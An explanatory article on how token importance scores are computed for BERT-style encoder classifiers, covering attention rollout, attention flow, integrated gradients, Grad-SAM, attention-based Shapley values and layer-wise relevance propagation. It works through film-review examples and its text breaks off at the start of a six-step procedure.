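# Token importance scores in transformer encoder classifiers and their use in explaining concepts

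## Encoder classifiers, token scores and concepts

A transformer encoder classifier is a neural network that takes in a whole text at once and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. It outputs the label with a probability but no reasons. To get something like reasons, researchers compute a token importance score for each word or word piece, which measures how much that piece counted towards the label. They usually display the scores as a heat map over the text. The same methods can be applied to the network's internal vectors, which contain directions and clusters that seem to match ideas a person can name, such as acting or plot. A researcher can then compute which words of a review activated such a concept.

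Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known encoder in *BERT*. BERT first learns from unlabelled text by predicting masked words. A developer then fine-tunes it by training all its weights further on labelled examples of one task. Encoders of this kind now screen requests to larger models. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) built versions with 145 to 209 million parameters that check requests for unsafe content and personal data before a large language model receives them. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) found that fine-tuned BERT-family models matched or beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simple labelling tasks, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost.

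### From a film review to a label

A classifier might receive the review "The acting was superb, but the plot dragged." A tokenizer splits it into tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces. Common words stay whole, while a rarer one such as "unwatchable" may break into several pieces. The tokenizer also adds the special tokens [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end, so this review becomes twelve tokens, including the comma and the full stop.

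Each token then becomes a vector, called its embedding. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two main versions of BERT, an embedding has 768 numbers and is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to. Position matters because "The acting was superb, but the plot dragged" and "The plot was superb, but the acting dragged" have the same tokens but different meanings.

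The vectors pass through twelve layers, and in each layer self-attention moves information between tokens. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the operation its standard form. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$,

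$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax makes every entry positive and rescales each row to sum to 1. What it yields, before the multiplication by $V$, is a 12-by-12 matrix of attention weights. If the row for "dragged" held 0.6 under "plot" and 0.4 under "dragged" itself, the output at that position would be six parts the value of "plot" to four parts its own. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the dot products from growing so large that the softmax saturates and its gradients all but vanish.

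Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices. The layer concatenates their outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix. BERT-base has twelve layers with twelve heads each, so a single pass over this review produces 144 attention matrices.

A skip connection adds the attention step's input $x$ to its output, and the layer normalises the sum, giving $\text{LayerNorm}(x+\text{Sublayer}(x))$. A token's vector is therefore carried forward even if attention gives it no weight. A small feed-forward network, also with a skip connection, then transforms each position separately. Information moves between tokens only in the attention step.

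The classification head takes only the final hidden state $C$ of the [CLS] token and multiplies it by a learned matrix $W$ with one row per label. This gives the logits, $CW^\top$, which a softmax turns into probabilities. If the logits are 1.6 for positive and 0.4 for negative, the gap of 1.2 gives "positive" a probability of about 0.77. "Superb" and "dragged" can influence that probability only through the information that attention has carried into the [CLS] position. Devlin and colleagues note that $C$ is not a meaningful summary of the sentence before fine-tuning, which is a good reason to explain the fine-tuned classifier rather than the pretrained model.

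### Three questions about a prediction

Attribution divides one output of a model among the parts of its input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it for a network $F$, an input $x$ with $n$ features and a baseline $x'$ that represents the absence of a signal. The attribution is a vector $(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. Contributions are signed, so for the label "positive", one would expect "superb" to score above zero and "dragged" to score below zero.

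Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, compute token scores for the class logit, before the softmax. A probability depends on all the logits, so a word can raise the probability of "positive" just by lowering the logit for "negative". A score for the probability would combine this effect with the word's effect on the "positive" logit. They also caution against reading the scores as causal, since most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference, and these support causal claims only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

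Once concepts come in, there are three different things to ask about the same review:

- Which tokens raised this class score? The output to explain is the logit, and the tokens share the credit.
- Which concepts raised this class score? The output is still the logit, but the credit goes to directions or clusters in the hidden states.
- Which tokens evoked a given concept? The output is now a concept score, a number for how strongly the concept is present in a hidden state, and the tokens share the credit again.

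In *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) use film reviews and news articles to study both how a concept affects the label and which words are behind the concept. For BERT, their concept score is the dot product of the [CLS] hidden state and the concept's direction, set to zero below a threshold. They measure a concept's effect on the label by removing the concept and recording the change in the prediction. To find the words behind a concept, they pass its score back to the input to get normalised token scores.

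A token can strongly evoke a concept that has little effect on the prediction. In the example review, "plot" may evoke a plot concept very strongly while that concept hardly changes the logit, because the classifier relies on "dragged" and "superb". A map from the concept to its tokens would then be correct but would not explain the label. Zhao and colleagues found that removing concepts extracted by earlier methods often changed the prediction very little.

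Token scores and concepts also differ in scope, since a set of token scores explains one prediction, while statements about concepts usually concern the model's behaviour over many texts. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) uses token attributions to explain single predictions and concept sensitivity to explain the model. Its measure of concept sensitivity builds on TCAV, which is the share of a class's inputs for which a small step along the concept's direction raises the class score. Going from single predictions to the whole model loses information. For example, a concept that adds 0.3 to the score in half the reviews and subtracts 0.3 in the other half has an average effect of zero, unless one averages absolute values, as Zhao and colleagues do in their tests.

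### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A heat map of a review that highlights "superb" and "dragged" is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the classifier actually relies on "but", having learned from its training data that reviews containing that word tend to be negative. A faithful map would highlight "but", which would look odd, and a reader might well reject it.

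They illustrate the danger with an invented system whose heat map marks random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users come to trust the nicer-looking maps and do better at their task, even though the maps don't reflect how the model decides. Better user performance is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. They also reject human ratings as evidence, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. They exclude comparison with human-marked "correct" words because these are the words the model ought to use, which may not be the ones it does use.

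Heat maps also rely on the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. "Not bad" is hard to explain this way, because the two words together are mild praise and a single number for each can't show that. Since any explanation simplifies the model, Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to be out of reach. They argue for measuring faithfulness by degree, for a particular task and model or for a particular region of inputs, which seems the only workable standard for token scores.

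### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to one input number is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all these rates in one backward pass. Multiplying each gradient by its input value gives a simple attribution. This method is modelled on how analysts interpret a linear model, where they multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature.

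Scoring an input by its gradient can fail badly in a neural network. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero, even though raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

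$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points replaces the integral:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)\approx(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is one half and the attribution is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, which equals the change in output. Approximating the integral with 20 steps gives 0.9, and 200 steps give 0.99, if the gradient at the kink is counted as zero. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. The attributions must add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property known as completeness, so if the sum is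 off, the number of steps $m$ needs to be larger. For text, the input numbers are the entries of the embeddings, so a token's score is the sum of the attributions over its 768 entries, and the token scores also add up to $F(x)-F(x')$.

The baseline is the method's weak point because changing it can change the scores completely. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, though they admit that it corresponds to no valid text. In their translation model they zeroed every token except the start and end markers, which for BERT would suggest leaving [CLS] and [SEP] in place. Sarpong and Commey show the effect of changing the baseline with $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, each variable receives one half, but with $(1,0)$, the first receives 0 and the second receives 1.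 Both results are correct because they measure changes from different baselines, so readers can't tell which comparison a heat map shows unless its baseline is stated.

The 2017 paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved four corrected versions, each for a specific set of axioms and class of methods.

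One of the original properties of integrated gradients is that two networks that give the same output for every input always get the same token scores, even if their internal computations differ. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a requirement, and they fault layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers, for violating it. But if a faithful explanation has to match the network's intermediate computations, two networks that compute the same output differently may need different explanations. Integrated gradients is therefore better justified as an explanation of how the score depends on the text than of the steps the network takes to compute it.

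### The procedure in order

A full explanation by tokens and concepts takes seven steps.

1. Choose the output to explain, normally the logit of one class for one text.
2. Score the tokens. The options include attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all layers, as well as LRP, integrated gradients and combinations of these.
3. Normalise the scores, so that a display can show them on a common scale.
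4. Test the scores against the classifier, for instance by deleting the top-scoring tokens and recording how far the logit falls.
5. Extract concepts by searching the hidden states of many texts for recurring directions or clusters.
6. Map each concept to tokens by repeating the scoring with the concept score in place of the logit.
7. Test again, this time on two points: whether deleting the highlighted tokens lowers the concept score, and whether removing the concept changes the prediction.

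## Scoring tokens from attention weights

Getting token scores from attention weights takes less extra computation than any other method, because the classifier already computes the weights when it predicts a label. The weights also resemble importance scores, since they are shares that sum to 1. But BERT-base produces 144 attention matrices per review, so getting one score per token requires choosing which entries to use and how to combine them.

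### The [CLS] row of the last layer

The classification head takes only the final [CLS] state, so the simplest choice is the attention that [CLS] gives each token in the last layer. The score of token $i$ is the average of this weight over the $H$ heads:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(L,h)}_{\text{CLS},i}$$

where $A^{(L,h)}$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ in the last layer, $L$.

This score's weakness is that a position in the last layer no longer corresponds to one word. After eleven layers of mixing, the vector at the position of "plot" also contains information from "dragged", "acting" and the rest of the review, so a high weight on that position doesn't show which of them mattered. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the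 cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular because "key" is. The model was 96% accurate, yet in the examples the paper plots, attention from [CLS] was almost uniform above the third layer.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

To trace the weights back to the input tokens, Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout, which has four steps:

1. In each layer $l$, average the heads to get a single matrix $A^{(l)}$.
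2. Form $\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\big(A^{(l)}+I\big)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.
3. Multiply these matrices from the top layer to the bottom, $R=\hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$.
4. Read the [CLS] row of $R$.

The identity matrix represents the skip connection. If one ignores the value matrices, a layer turns the stacked token vectors $V$ into $V+AV=(A+I)V$, and halving $A+I$ makes its rows sum to 1 again. For each input token, the matrix product then multiplies the weights along every path from [CLS] at the top down to that token and adds the results.

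Take a classifier with two layers and an input of three tokens, [CLS], "not" and "good". In the top layer, the [CLS] row is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). In the bottom layer, the rows are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for [CLS], (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for "not" and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) for "good". Averaging each row with the matching row of the identity matrix and multiplying gives

$$(0.6,\;0.1,\;0.3)\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.15&0.15\\0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.05&0.35&0.6\end{pmatrix}=(0.445,\;0.275,\;0.28)$$

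The score for "good", for example, is $0.6\times0.15+0.1\times0.1+0.3\times0.6=0.28$. In the top layer "good" had three times the weight of "not", but after rollout their scores are nearly equal. In the bottom layer the position of "good" attended mostly to "not", so much of what [CLS] later drew from that position came from "not". For a negated phrase, these scores are more sensible than the top-layer weights alone.

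It also depends heavily on the factor of one half. Without the identity matrix, the same product would be (0.18, 0.60, 0.22), and "not" would score almost three times as high as the second-highest token. Rollout gives the skip connection and the attention step equal shares in every layer, regardless of the sizes of the two vectors that the layer adds together.

Attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed alongside rollout, treats the adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest amount that could flow from [CLS] in the top layer to each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the three paths to "good" carry 0.15, 0.1 and 0.3, for a total score of 0.55. "Not" also scores 0.55, and [CLS] scores 0.75. The scores don't sum to 1, because the method computes each token's maximum separately.

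Flow is also much slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema give its running time as proportional to $d^2n^4$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, compared with $dn^2$ for rollout. For 12 layers and 128 tokens, the ratio is about 200,000. According to *AtMan* (2023), earlier researchers had trouble using flow on BERT-sized models.

In the verb task, rollout and flow both agreed with leave-one-out scores better than last-layer attention did. The results for sentiment were less encouraging. For DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) fine-tuned on film reviews, the rank correlation with gradient scores was 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for flow and 0.09 for raw attention.

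### What the weights leave out

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its weight. A weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 on a value vector of length 1 contributes one of length 0.2. Rollout would rank the two tokens in the wrong order. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a correction by Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) that uses the length of the transformed vectors as well as the weights.

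Rollout also omits the normalisation steps, the feed-forward networks and the matrix that combines the heads. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) conclude from these omissions, in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, that rollout scores are neither causal effects nor faithful attributions of the whole model. They use rollout only to study how attention spreads information.

Attention-based scores also omit the sign of a token's effect and the class being explained, which both matter especially for classifiers. Attention weights are never negative, so "dragged" can't receive a score below zero for the label "positive", even if it lowers that label's logit. The scores also don't depend on the classifier's output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout estimates what reaches [CLS] regardless of which class has the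 highest logit. Rollout, attention flow and last-layer attention are all class-agnostic, meaning that each produces the same map for "positive" as for "negative".

### Weight on uninformative tokens

Trained transformers put a lot of attention on tokens that contain almost no information about the text, called attention sinks. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), heads in BERT often attend to [CLS] in the early layers, [SEP] in the middle layers and full stops in the deep layers. A common explanation is that the softmax forces every row of attention weights to sum to 1, so a head must distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant to it, and putting that weight on a token with little content does the least harm. In line with this, *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that in language models the value vectors of sink tokens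 vary much less than those of other tokens. A large weight on a sink may therefore change the output very little.

Multiplying attention matrices across layers makes the problem worse. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, plotted rollout matrices for different texts and found them alike, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens. At each layer, a path either goes through attention or takes the skip connection, so they split rollout by the number of attention steps on each path. Sinks were weakest on paths with one attention step and stronger on paths with two.

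Their formula also shows that the single-step paths, which best distinguish one text from another, hardly affect the map. In a model with $N$ layers, paths with $k$ attention steps make up $\binom{N}{k}/2^N$ of the rollout. With twelve layers, single-step paths make up 0.3% of it, while paths with five, six or seven steps together make up 61%.

Liang and colleagues also trained an image classifier on attention maps from several encoders to recognise which text each map came from. They then tested it on maps from ELECTRA-base, an encoder not used in training. The classifier identified the text from 95.2% of the single-step maps but only 13.6% of the rollout maps. Part of that gap may come from differences between encoders rather than from rollout maps being similar across texts.

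Within a single text, the rows of a rollout matrix can also become alike. Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient $\kappa$, which is half the largest total difference between two rows:

$$\kappa(R)=\tfrac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j|R_{ij}-R_{kj}|$$

The coefficient $\kappa(R)$ of a matrix $R$ is 1 if two of its rows put their weight on entirely different tokens and 0 if all its rows are equal. When $\kappa(R)$ is small, every row is close to the average row. The coefficient of a product of matrices is at most the product of their coefficients. The bottom layer in the "not good" example has $\kappa=0.65$, so twelve layers like it would give a rollout with $\kappa$ of at most $0.65^{12}\approx0.006$. The [CLS] row would then be practically the same as any other token's row, and the map would no longer be specific to [CLS]. Biccari and colleagues found that the rows became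 more alike with depth in transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, but they did not test text classifiers.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, questioned whether attention weights explain predictions. They mainly used BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, rather than transformers. In these models, a single attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and the output depends on that average. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

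Jain and Wallace compared the BiLSTM's attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores. On film reviews from the IMDB dataset, the average Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts, it was 0.14 or less. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the BiLSTM lowers the correlation by mixing words, since each weight applies to a hidden state that may contain information from the whole text. The same concern applies to BERT, which mixes words in every layer.

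"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different attention weights would change a prediction by altering the weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had held most of the attention. The paper also searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and often found some close to the maximum possible distance. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the altered weights highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. In diabetes detection from hospital records, however, a few words strongly indicate a positive case, and moving attention away from them did change the output.

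Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but not the argument based on altered weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights jointly with its other parameters, so weights inserted by hand don't come from any trained model. An average IMDB review also has 179 tokens and therefore 179 weights to adjust, while the output is a single number, so many settings of the weights unsurprisingly give the same output.

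Their own experiments change the model instead of just its weights:

- **Uniform attention.** They trained models that had to give every word equal weight. On two news datasets the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell by less than 0.01. These models hardly need attention, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets as unsuitable for the debate. On IMDB the score fell from 0.902 to 0.879 and on the diabetes task from 0.775 to 0.706.
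- **Random seeds.** They retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For film-review sentences it varied little. For the negative diabetes cases it varied a lot, which makes the altered weights that Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable.
- **Borrowed weights.** They trained a simple network that processes each word in isolation and imposed attention weights on it from outside. On IMDB it scored 0.863 with uniform weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with weights from the BiLSTM.
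- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. On IMDB it reached an average distance of 0.41, on a scale that ends at 0.69, with no loss of accuracy. When they imposed the weights of a more extreme adversary on the simple network, its score fell to 0.700.

The last experiment supports both sides. The adversary's weights scored poorly, which suggests that ordinary training produces weights with real information about which words are useful. The exception among the four datasets was a task about anaemia, where the adversary's weights worked as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter also concede that the adversary's existence should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction. For sentences from film reviews, they could move the attention weights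 almost arbitrarily far from the originals without affecting the predictions.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not ground truth, that many irrelevant words may lower the correlation, and that one prediction can have several good explanations. Taken together, both papers support a fairly modest claim, that attention weights are informative about which words matter, but an unusually high weight on a word is weak evidence that the word produced the prediction. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

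### Attention multiplied by its gradients

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered attention weights in trained text classifiers and found many cases in which gradients predicted the effect of a weight better than its size did. Grad-SAM, which Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Grad-SAM*, uses both. For a logit $s$, the score of token $i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{LHN}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{N}A^{(l,h)}_{ji}\;\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{(l,h)}_{ji}}\right)$$

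where $A^{(l,h)}_{ji}$ is the weight that token $j$ gives token $i$. The sum runs over all layers, all heads and all $N$ attending tokens, not just [CLS]. A token scores highly if it receives a lot of attention and if still more attention would raise the logit. Special tokens such as [CLS] and [SEP] go to the bottom of the ranking by definition.

Suppose the "positive" logit in the "not good" example has a gradient of 2 with respect to the top-layer weight on "good" and −3 with respect to the weight on "not". With weights of 0.6 and 0.2, the entries are 1.2 for "good" and 0 for "not". If the gradients of the "negative" logit have the opposite signs, its entries are 0 for "good" and 0.6 for "not". The scores are therefore class-specific. They also include some of what rollout omits, since the gradient of a weight depends on the value vector it multiplies and on everything the network computes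 afterwards. However, the scores still don't show negative contributions. In the map for "positive", "not" gets the same zero as an irrelevant word, even though it lowers the logit.

Barkan and colleagues set negative gradients to zero because they found many weights near zero with negative gradients, whose sum could cancel the few large positive entries. To test this, they kept only the top 20% of tokens in news articles from the AG News dataset and masked the rest. BERT's F1 score was 0.921 with the tokens Grad-SAM chose, 0.778 when the same method kept negative gradients, and 0.942 on the full text. Ranking tokens by [CLS] attention alone gave 0.911. When they masked the top 20% instead, Grad-SAM's ranking hurt performance more than the [CLS] ranking on three of four datasets, but less on AG News.

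### Shapley values from attention

Eggen and colleagues combine the Grad-SAM entries in a different way, with a method from game theory. The Shapley value divides the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. If $v(S)$ is the payoff that a group $S$ of the $N$ players achieves, player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

which is the average amount that $i$ adds when the players join in random order. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, treats the tokens as players and the model's output as the payoff. This requires running the model again and again with different tokens masked.

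Eggen and colleagues avoid the repeated runs by defining the payoff from the matrix

$$M=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}A^{(l,h)}\circ\text{ReLU}\big(G^{(l,h)}\big)$$

where $G^{(l,h)}$ holds the gradients of the class logit with respect to the attention weights and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. Computing $M$ takes one forward and one backward pass. They propose three games. In the [CLS] game, the payoff of a group of tokens is the sum of their entries in the [CLS] row, $v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}M_{\text{CLS},i}$. In the mutual game, it is the sum of $M_{ij}+M_{ji}$ over all pairs in the group. The third game replaces this sum for each pair with the larger of its two entries.

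The [CLS] game doesn't need game theory. Token $i$ adds exactly $M_{\text{CLS},i}$ to every group it joins:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=M_{\text{CLS},i}\quad\text{for every }S$$

For each size $s$, the Shapley weights of the $\binom{N-1}{s}$ groups without $i$ add up to $1/N$. Since $s$ takes $N$ values, all the weights sum to 1. Token $i$ adds $M_{\text{CLS},i}$ to every group, so $\phi_i=M_{\text{CLS},i}$. For instance, if "not" has the entry 0.1 and "good" has 0.3, "good" adds 0.3 whether it joins first or second. Eggen and colleagues themselves note that the values in this game only reproduce the original entries up to scale.

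Although this game is the simplest, it performed best. The table gives results for BERT on two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDb, and on AG News. The first number in each cell is comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted score after masking the top tokens (higher is better). The second is sufficiency, the drop when only the top tokens remain (lower is better).

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
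|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 / 0.279 | 0.039 / 0.302 | 0.020 / 0.296 |
| [CLS] attention without gradients | 0.134 / 0.221 | 0.133 / 0.237 | 0.087 / 0.208 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 / 0.191 | 0.115 / 0.229 | 0.086 / 0.201 |
| Mutual game | 0.166 / 0.178 | 0.125 / 0.213 | 0.102 / 0.187 |
| [CLS] game | 0.227 / 0.153 | 0.236 / 0.208 | 0.144 / 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219 / 0.149 | 0.178 / 0.179 | 0.163 / 0.160 |

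The [CLS] game comes close to SHAP with a fraction of the computation. On IMDb, it has higher comprehensiveness, but SHAP has better sufficiency. The improvement over Grad-SAM comes from the choice of rows, not from Shapley values. Both methods use the same matrix, but Grad-SAM sums over all rows, while the [CLS] game uses only the row that feeds the classification head.

The mutual game has a shortcut too. The derivation by Eggen and colleagues simplifies to half the sum of a token's pair scores plus small corrections from the diagonal of $M$:

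$$\phi_i=\frac12\sum_{j\neq i}(M_{ij}+M_{ji})+\frac{M_{ii}}{N}-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{j\neq i}M_{jj}$$

The same shortcut works for the third game, although they hold that it does not because taking a maximum is not linear. The larger of $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$ is a fixed number for each pair, whatever group the pair belongs to, so the derivation works with that number in place of the sum. For longer texts, they estimate the game's values from 100 sampled groups. This sampling was unnecessary and probably hurt the results: on IMDb, comprehensiveness was 0.120 with one way of sampling groups and 0.059 with another.

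Like Grad-SAM, all three games are also limited by crediting an entry from the twelfth layer to the token at that position, although the vector there already mixes information from the whole text. Unlike the gradient-weighted scores, rollout traces this mixture back to the input, but it ignores the class, which they take into account.

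## Scoring tokens by propagating relevance from the output

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the class into account and also traces information back to the input tokens. It starts with the score of the chosen class and works backwards through the classifier's operations, dividing the score assigned to each operation's output among its inputs. The share each input receives is its relevance. A token's importance score is the sum of the relevance of the 768 entries in its embedding. LRP can also start from a concept score.

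Bach and colleagues designed LRP in 2015 to score the pixels of images. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers, but only to compare attention heads, so the propagation stopped before it reached the input tokens. Propagating relevance all the way to the tokens requires rules for operations that the original method did not cover, and later methods differ mainly in those rules.

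### LRP on one linear layer

The central requirement of LRP is conservation, which means that a layer's inputs together receive exactly as much relevance as its outputs had:

$$\sum_i R_i=\sum_j R_j$$

If this holds at every layer, the token scores add up to the class score that the propagation started from.

A linear layer computes the outputs $z_j=\sum_i x_iw_{ij}$, so $x_iw_{ij}$ is the amount that input $i$ contributes to output $j$. The epsilon rule divides the relevance of each output in proportion to these contributions:

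$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}R_j$$

The positive-only rule ignores negative contributions and divides the relevance among the rest:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{(x_iw_{ij})^+}{\sum_k(x_kw_{kj})^+}R_j$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero.

For example, take a layer with inputs 1, 2 and 1. The weights are 3, 1 and −1 for the first output and 1, 1 and −1 for the second, so the outputs are 4 and 2. Suppose their relevances are 2 and 1. With a negligible $\varepsilon$, the first input receives $\tfrac34\times2=1.5$ from the first output and $\tfrac12\times1=0.5$ from the second.

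| Input | Contribution to first output | Contribution to second output | Relevance, epsilon rule | Relevance, positive-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.47 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Both rules conserve the total of 3, but only the epsilon rule shows that the third input lowered both outputs.

The epsilon rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions to an output are 3, 2 and −4.9, the output is 0.1, and a relevance of 2 splits into 60, 40 and −98. The sum is still 2, but the individual scores are hardly meaningful. Setting $\varepsilon=0.1$ makes the rule more stable and halves the scores to 30, 20 and −49, but their sum falls to 1, so relevance is no longer conserved. A bias in the layer also absorbs relevance. With a bias of 1, the first output in the table would be 5, and its inputs would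 receive only 1.6 of the 2 units.

The gamma rule gives positive contributions extra weight without dropping the negative ones. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) use it in *AttnLRP* for image transformers, whose relevance maps are otherwise noisy. They found the epsilon rule sufficient for language models.

For a linear function without a bias, the epsilon rule gives the same scores as leaving out one input at a time (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*). A transformer is far from linear, so the two methods aren't guaranteed to agree on one.

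### What goes wrong in a transformer

The original positive-only rule assumes that activations are never negative, which is true after a ReLU. BERT uses a smoother function called GELU, which turns −1 into about −0.16. If the next weight is −2, the contribution is about +0.32, but a rule that separately takes the positive parts of the activation and the weight drops it. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) therefore keeps every activation-weight pair whose product is not negative, as in the formula above.

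Skip connections cause a more serious problem. When a network adds two vectors $u$ and $v$, the proportional rule gives $u_j$ the share $u_j/(u_j+v_j)$ of the relevance, which can be very large if $u_j$ and $v_j$ have opposite signs. In an example by Chefer and colleagues, $u = (e^a, e^b)$ and $v = (1-e^a, 1-e^b)$ for large $a$ and $b$, and each entry of $u+v$ has a relevance of 1.

Both entries of $u+v$ are 1, so the relevance is $R^u=u$ and $R^v=v$. With $a=5$ and $b=6$, $u$ receives about 148 and 403, while $v$ receives about −147 and −402, and the total is still 2. Conservation therefore does not prevent relevance values from becoming very large, and this can happen at any of BERT-base's 24 skip connections.

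Attention also multiplies activations by other activations, when it multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. If the product $0.5\times4=2$ has relevance 2, the rule gives all of that relevance to one factor when it treats the other as a fixed weight. Applying the rule to both factors therefore gives each of them 2, for a total of 4. Chefer and colleagues prove that the same doubling happens for whole matrices.

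### Transformer attribution

Chefer and colleagues combine LRP with the gradients of the attention weights and with the multiplication across layers that rollout uses. Their method, transformer attribution, has six steps:

1. Choose a class, which need not be the predicted one. Give its output a relevance of 1 and all other outputs 0.
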